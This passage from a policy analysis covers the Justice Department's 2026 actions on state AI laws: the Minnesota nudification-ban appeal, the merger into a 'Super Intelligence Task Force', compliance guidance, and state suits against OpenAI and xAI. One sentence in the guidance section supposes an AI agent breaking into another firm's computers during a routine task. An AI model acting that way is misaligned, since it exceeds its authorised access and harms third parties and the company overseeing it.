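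The Eighth Circuit granted the request on October 2. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), citing CBS Minnesota, reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Courts usually consider much the same four factors for this kind of injunction as for a preliminary one, so the appeals judges probably thought xAI had a serious case and disagreed with Frank about the harm, though this is only an inference. The order does not establish that HF 1606 is unconstitutional, and nothing in it suggests that the federal filing made a difference.

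It is also unclear whom the order protects. News outlets reported that the court put the law on hold, but xAI had originally asked Frank to block enforcement only against xAI. If the appeals court granted only that, Ellison can still pursue the many small apps that exist mainly to undress people in photos. FOX 9 found in August that some apps were still producing explicit images after the ban began, while Grok refused the station's requests.

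The appeal itself was still pending on October 5, three days after the order. When Frank refused the injunction in September, he had not ruled on Minnesota's motion to dismiss because he had put the motion on hold on September 1 at both sides' request.

### An awkward law to oppose

Trump had signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, and the White House had said in the spring of 2026 that it supported AI rules to protect minors. The child-safety exemption in his December 2025 order covered only proposals to Congress, so it did not prevent the department from criticizing Minnesota's law. Few voters would know about this limit, and many would see federal lawyers helping Elon Musk's company oppose a ban on fake nude pictures, including pictures of children.

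The department had itself prosecuted a Minnesota school district employee who used AI to make sexual abuse images of children in his care, and legislators had a report of that case when they considered HF 1606. Meanwhile, xAI was facing several lawsuits, including a class action by five children over images they say users made with Grok, and a suit by two Arkansas families over images of their daughters.

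Ellison said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that there were "plenty of worthy debates to have about AI policy", but that this was not one of them. Jessica Hanson, the Democrat who wrote the bill, went further and connected the filing with the administration's handling of the Jeffrey Epstein files. Her only evidence was what she called "coincidences", but her attack shows how easily opponents could use the case against the administration.

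The department could still have defended its position, since one can consistently support punishing people who publish fake nude images and oppose a broad ban on the tools. Klasfeld notes that two free-speech groups, the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, also thought some of the law's language went too far. But neither federal statute in the department's comparison bans nudification tools themselves, so if Minnesota loses, victims will be left with laws that mostly apply after someone has published an image.

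The awkwardness may explain why the department did so little against HF 1606, filing only a single brief that asked for no particular result. The department was willing to sue Minnesota over another law from the same session, since the United States brought one of the three lawsuits against the state's prediction-market ban. A First Amendment claim against HF 1606 would also have been harder for the department to bring in its own name, because it had no statute like the one that let it intervene in Colorado.

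## The merger into the Super Intelligence Task Force

The AI Litigation Task Force lasted nine months as a separate unit. In an internal memo dated October 13, 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche merged it into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which the Justice Department announced on November 5. The new task force deals mainly with crime, and the department has said almost nothing about what will happen to the challenges to state AI laws.

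### A new attorney general and a new name for AI

An acting attorney general certified the Colorado intervention on April 24, so Pam Bondi had left the department's top job by then, less than four months after she created the task force. Blanche, who had been Bondi's deputy, was acting attorney general by mid-July, according to Law360's *Blanche Called Anti-Weaponization Fund 'Mistake,' Per Durbin*. He was attorney general by September 29.

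The change of attorney general probably made little difference to the task force at first. Bondi's memo named the attorney general or a designee as chair, so that role passed to Blanche with the job, and his previous office already had a seat on the task force.

Bondi had complained that 50 sets of state rules would burden companies. Blanche opposed AI regulation for a different reason, arguing that existing law was enough. He said of new AI laws that "we don't need it" (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*). His argument commits the department to enforcing existing law against AI companies, which is roughly the job he gave the new task force two weeks later.

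At about the same time, in the last days of September, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Goudsward (2026), in *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, acting Deputy Attorney General Trent McCotter told Justice Department staff on October 6 to use the new term "to the maximum extent permitted by law", including in court filings "when appropriate". The state statutes still refer to artificial intelligence, and the new federal term does not change which systems they cover.

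Goudsward also reported that hacking incidents had soured the public's view of AI. Trump was still resisting new regulation, but he had said that the Justice Department would rein in the technology if necessary, a promise that explains the new task force better than the change of name does.

### What Blanche's memo did with the state-law work

Stanciuc summarizes a report by the news site Nextgov on the October 13 memo. The Super Intelligence Task Force absorbs the older unit, sets priorities for AI prosecutions and writes the rules for bringing them. It also coordinates the department's civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). A lawsuit against a state would be a civil case, so it could fit within that role.

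"Absorb" could mean that the old members continue as a subgroup with the same job, or that their assignment lapses as they take on new ones. No new instruction to continue or stop challenging state laws has become public.

The "sole responsibility" clause in Trump's December 2025 order makes the merger a little awkward, because an attorney general cannot amend an executive order by memo. Blanche has followed the order if the old unit survives inside the new one with no other duties, but he has arguably departed from it if the unit's members now also work on fraud and foreign hackers. Trump may have approved such a departure, and outsiders could not sue over it anyway, because section 9 of the order gives them no enforceable rights.

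The duty to consult four White House advisers about targets also comes from the order, so the merger did not end it. Jay Clayton, the new task force's main White House contact, is not one of the four.

### Crime, fraud and foreign misuse

Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss lead the new task force. Woodward, the associate attorney general, was vice chair of the old one. Weiss is an associate deputy attorney general in the office that Blanche used to run.

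According to J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), an automated rewrite of the press release, the department's announcement described three kinds of offender: foreign states and hackers working for them, international criminal organizations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or "other unlawful conduct". Blanche promised to prosecute anyone who used AI to target taxpayers, critical infrastructure or national security.

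J News Network's account of the release does not mention state laws, which were the old task force's only subject. Weiss said the department should use law enforcement to "harden regular reporting on SI risk and response" and to make sure AI companies have internal controls that keep their systems behaving as intended.

Those aims resemble those of SB 53, California's frontier model law, but Weiss seems to want companies to report risks and control their systems under the threat of prosecution instead of under a statute written for AI. A company might reasonably prefer that approach because it leaves more room for judgment, but it also leaves the company less certain about what to report.

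The new body is the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Clayton, the intelligence director. The White House group adopted its charter on October 15, two days after Blanche's memo, and has 120 days to advise on how the government should handle rapid AI development, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That period ends in mid-February 2027.

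At its first official meeting, the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report from the president's outside council of science and technology advisers. The report is to cover three areas:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses;
- "model control and accountability".

Preemption is not on the list, but the council's co-chairs, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, both supported the 2025 moratorium. They could raise preemption under the third heading, since a report on accountability could discuss who should hold developers accountable.

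### What the December guidance asks of companies

On December 3, the department issued the new task force's first published work, nine pages of guidance on corporate compliance. The guidance applies to companies that "develop, deploy, or use SI", according to the Department of Justice (2026), so it covers a bank that uses an AI system to approve loans as well as the system's developer.

When federal prosecutors decide whether to charge a company, they consider whether it had a serious program for preventing and detecting crime. The guidance explains how prosecutors will judge such programs when AI is involved. Smalley reports that companies should be ready to tell prosecutors what tools they use to track and reduce risks, what they have authorized their AI to do, and how managers learn of incidents and respond to them.

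Neither instructing a system to "follow the law" nor limiting its technical permissions is enough by itself. Prosecutors will also ask whether a company's leaders appear to understand the risks. But a reasonable program can earn credit even if it fails to prevent misconduct, especially if the company reported the problem and found it in time to fix it.

The department also said that unplanned behavior by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable. Prosecutors will look for willful participation or willful blindness. If an AI agent broke into another firm's computers during a routine task, for example, a company that noticed and reported the break-in would be in a much better position than one whose managers had ignored earlier warnings.

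Weiss urged companies to "scope agent authority, monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing". The department insists that none of this is mandatory, and the guidance requires no particular testing method or recordkeeping. Still, prosecutors may give credit for early detection, which gives companies a good reason to pay for monitoring.

The federal guidance is weaker than SB 53 on disclosure. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but under the guidance a company may never have to explain its controls to anyone unless prosecutors investigate it. The guidance is broader in scope, however, because it has no revenue or computing threshold.

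Smalley links the guidance to a backlash from the public and some Republican lawmakers against the administration's hands-off approach. The department seems to be trying to answer that criticism without creating the kind of rules it opposes in the states.

### A minor task or a larger home

The merger could mean that challenging state laws has become a minor task. In April, Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the Civil Rights Division, said the department "will not stand on the sidelines" while states like Colorado coerced AI companies, Axios reported. In November, the officials who introduced the new task force talked about hackers, fraud and internal controls. The department's last known filing against a state AI law was its Minnesota brief of August 18, eight weeks before Blanche's memo.

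The department is still suing states over other issues. On December 3, the day it issued the AI guidance, it sued Illinois for a second time over in-state tuition for immigrants without legal status, according to the Department of Justice. It has also won a permanent injunction against California laws that restricted federal law enforcement operations. If state AI laws were still a high priority, the department would probably have brought a case against at least one of them by now.

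That silence is not conclusive, because seven weeks is a short time to prepare a constitutional case. The Colorado lawsuit is also still on hold, and the state's new law has not yet taken effect.

The other reading is that the work moved into a larger organization with more authority and better access to the White House. The main evidence is Woodward's role in the new body, since he had helped lead the old task force and signed the Minnesota brief. Blanche also merged the old unit instead of closing it. In November, Woodward said the new body had two purposes, preventing misuse and promoting innovation, and the administration has used the second to justify its attacks on state laws.

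At least one opponent still took the threat seriously after the merger. Broadband Breakfast reported on November 29 that the privacy group EPIC had contested every federal attempt at preemption since the December order. But EPIC opposes preemption by any branch of the federal government, so its campaign is weak evidence of what the Justice Department plans to do.

Woodward would supervise any case, but his role doesn't indicate whether he wants to bring one. He must now divide his attention between state laws and a long list of crimes. The previous chair was the attorney general, so the state-law work has also moved down a step in the hierarchy, at least on paper.

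The evidence therefore suggests that challenging state AI laws became a minor task, though the department has kept the option of reviving it. Politics may be part of the reason. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, candidates from both parties campaigned in the midterms on AI's effects on jobs, electricity bills and children, and Democrats won 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats. Blanche wrote his memo three weeks before the vote, so the results cannot have caused the merger, but he would have known that the public was growing more worried about AI.

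### The department's filings against state AI laws

The public record documents Justice Department filings against state AI laws in two cases during 2026.

| | Colorado | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Law | SB24-205, on algorithmic discrimination | HF 1606, on nudification tools |
| Date | April 24 | August 18 |
| Form | Intervention, with the department's own complaint | Statement of interest |
| Main argument | The law violates equal protection | The law goes further than two federal statutes |
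| Result by early December | No ruling; Colorado repealed the law before it took effect | Trial judge refused an injunction; appeals court then blocked enforcement during the appeal without giving reasons |

There may be more than two such filings, because statements of interest often attract little attention and the department has never published a list of its filings on state AI laws. No lawsuit by the United States against a state over an AI law is on record, and one would be much harder to miss.

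No judge is known to have accepted the department's arguments, so neither result counts as a win for those arguments. The department did not publicly credit the AI Litigation Task Force with either filing.

xAI started both lawsuits. The department supported the company in two of its three suits against state AI laws, apparently staying out of the California one, and there is no record of the department opposing such a law in a case that xAI did not bring. Its record says at least as much about which laws xAI disliked as about which ones the administration considered most burdensome.

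### The pollution case in Mississippi

The department also intervened in a third xAI case, which does not belong in the count. In April, the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued the company over gas turbines that power its data centers in Southaven, Mississippi, alleging that the turbines lack required permits and do not meet pollution limits. The NAACP wants a court to shut them down until xAI gets the permits and to impose penalties of $124,426 for each day of violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026).

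The NAACP is suing under the federal Clean Air Act, which lets private groups take polluters to court. Part of its claim concerns Mississippi's air-quality plan, but such plans are enforceable under the federal act and do not regulate AI development or use. Mississippi's environmental regulator decided that the turbines did not need Clean Air Act permits and declined to act against xAI, so the state is not resisting the federal government either.

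On October 23, the department asked the judge to declare that the NAACP's suit cannot continue over the federal government's objection. It makes two arguments:

1. The Clean Air Act lets the United States intervene in a private suit, and this right includes the power to dismiss the suit.
2. Article II of the Constitution puts the executive branch in charge of enforcing federal law, so a private group cannot go on enforcing it when the executive objects.

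The department says the suit threatens the power supply for "Super Intelligence innovation" that the military needs. It cites a declaration that xAI's Grok helped American forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The court had not ruled when Bot Mutiny reported the filing. The department did not say whether the turbines comply with the Clean Air Act.

Woodward signed this filing too, and it follows McCotter's instruction to use the new name for AI in court. It may be a better guide to the department's current interests than either state-law case, because it treats an AI company's operations as a matter of national security. But it challenges the right of private citizens to enforce a federal statute, and a win for the department would not weaken any state AI law.

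### State lawsuits that do not depend on AI laws

States have meanwhile kept suing AI companies. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, following Florida's suit in June, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states.

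States commonly sue companies for telling customers that an unsafe product is safe, using consumer-protection statutes, most of which long predate chatbots. The eight suits therefore appear to rest mainly on general consumer law, and a state does not need an AI statute to bring such a case.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 15. He alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). His office says the case is about cybersecurity incidents.

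Bonta's summary of California's suit does not name a statute, so it is harder to tell which kind of law the suit depends on. The claim that OpenAI misled people would fit California's Unfair Competition Law, which applies to every kind of business. The claim about safeguards could also involve SB 53, if OpenAI broke its own published safety framework. If Bonta did rely on SB 53, the Justice Department would for the first time have a pending case in which to oppose the law.

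The old task force's mandate is a poor fit for a general consumer-protection claim, because "State AI law" would not normally describe a ban on deceiving customers. The department's other lawyers could still file a brief supporting OpenAI if they thought a state was using consumer law to punish a chatbot for protected speech. But their department told companies only a few weeks earlier that "long-standing, pre-existing legal obligations" apply to AI, so they would have to explain why a state should not apply its ordinary laws to it. Blanche's reason for rejecting new AI laws would also help the states.

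More of these cases are likely. WilmerHale also expects a sharp rise in state AI legislation. It advises companies to check their exposure in states that have just elected new attorneys general, and to make sure any voluntary safety commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state officials. The federal guidance encourages companies to describe their controls in detail, and a state attorney general who obtained such a description could compare it with what the company told its customers.
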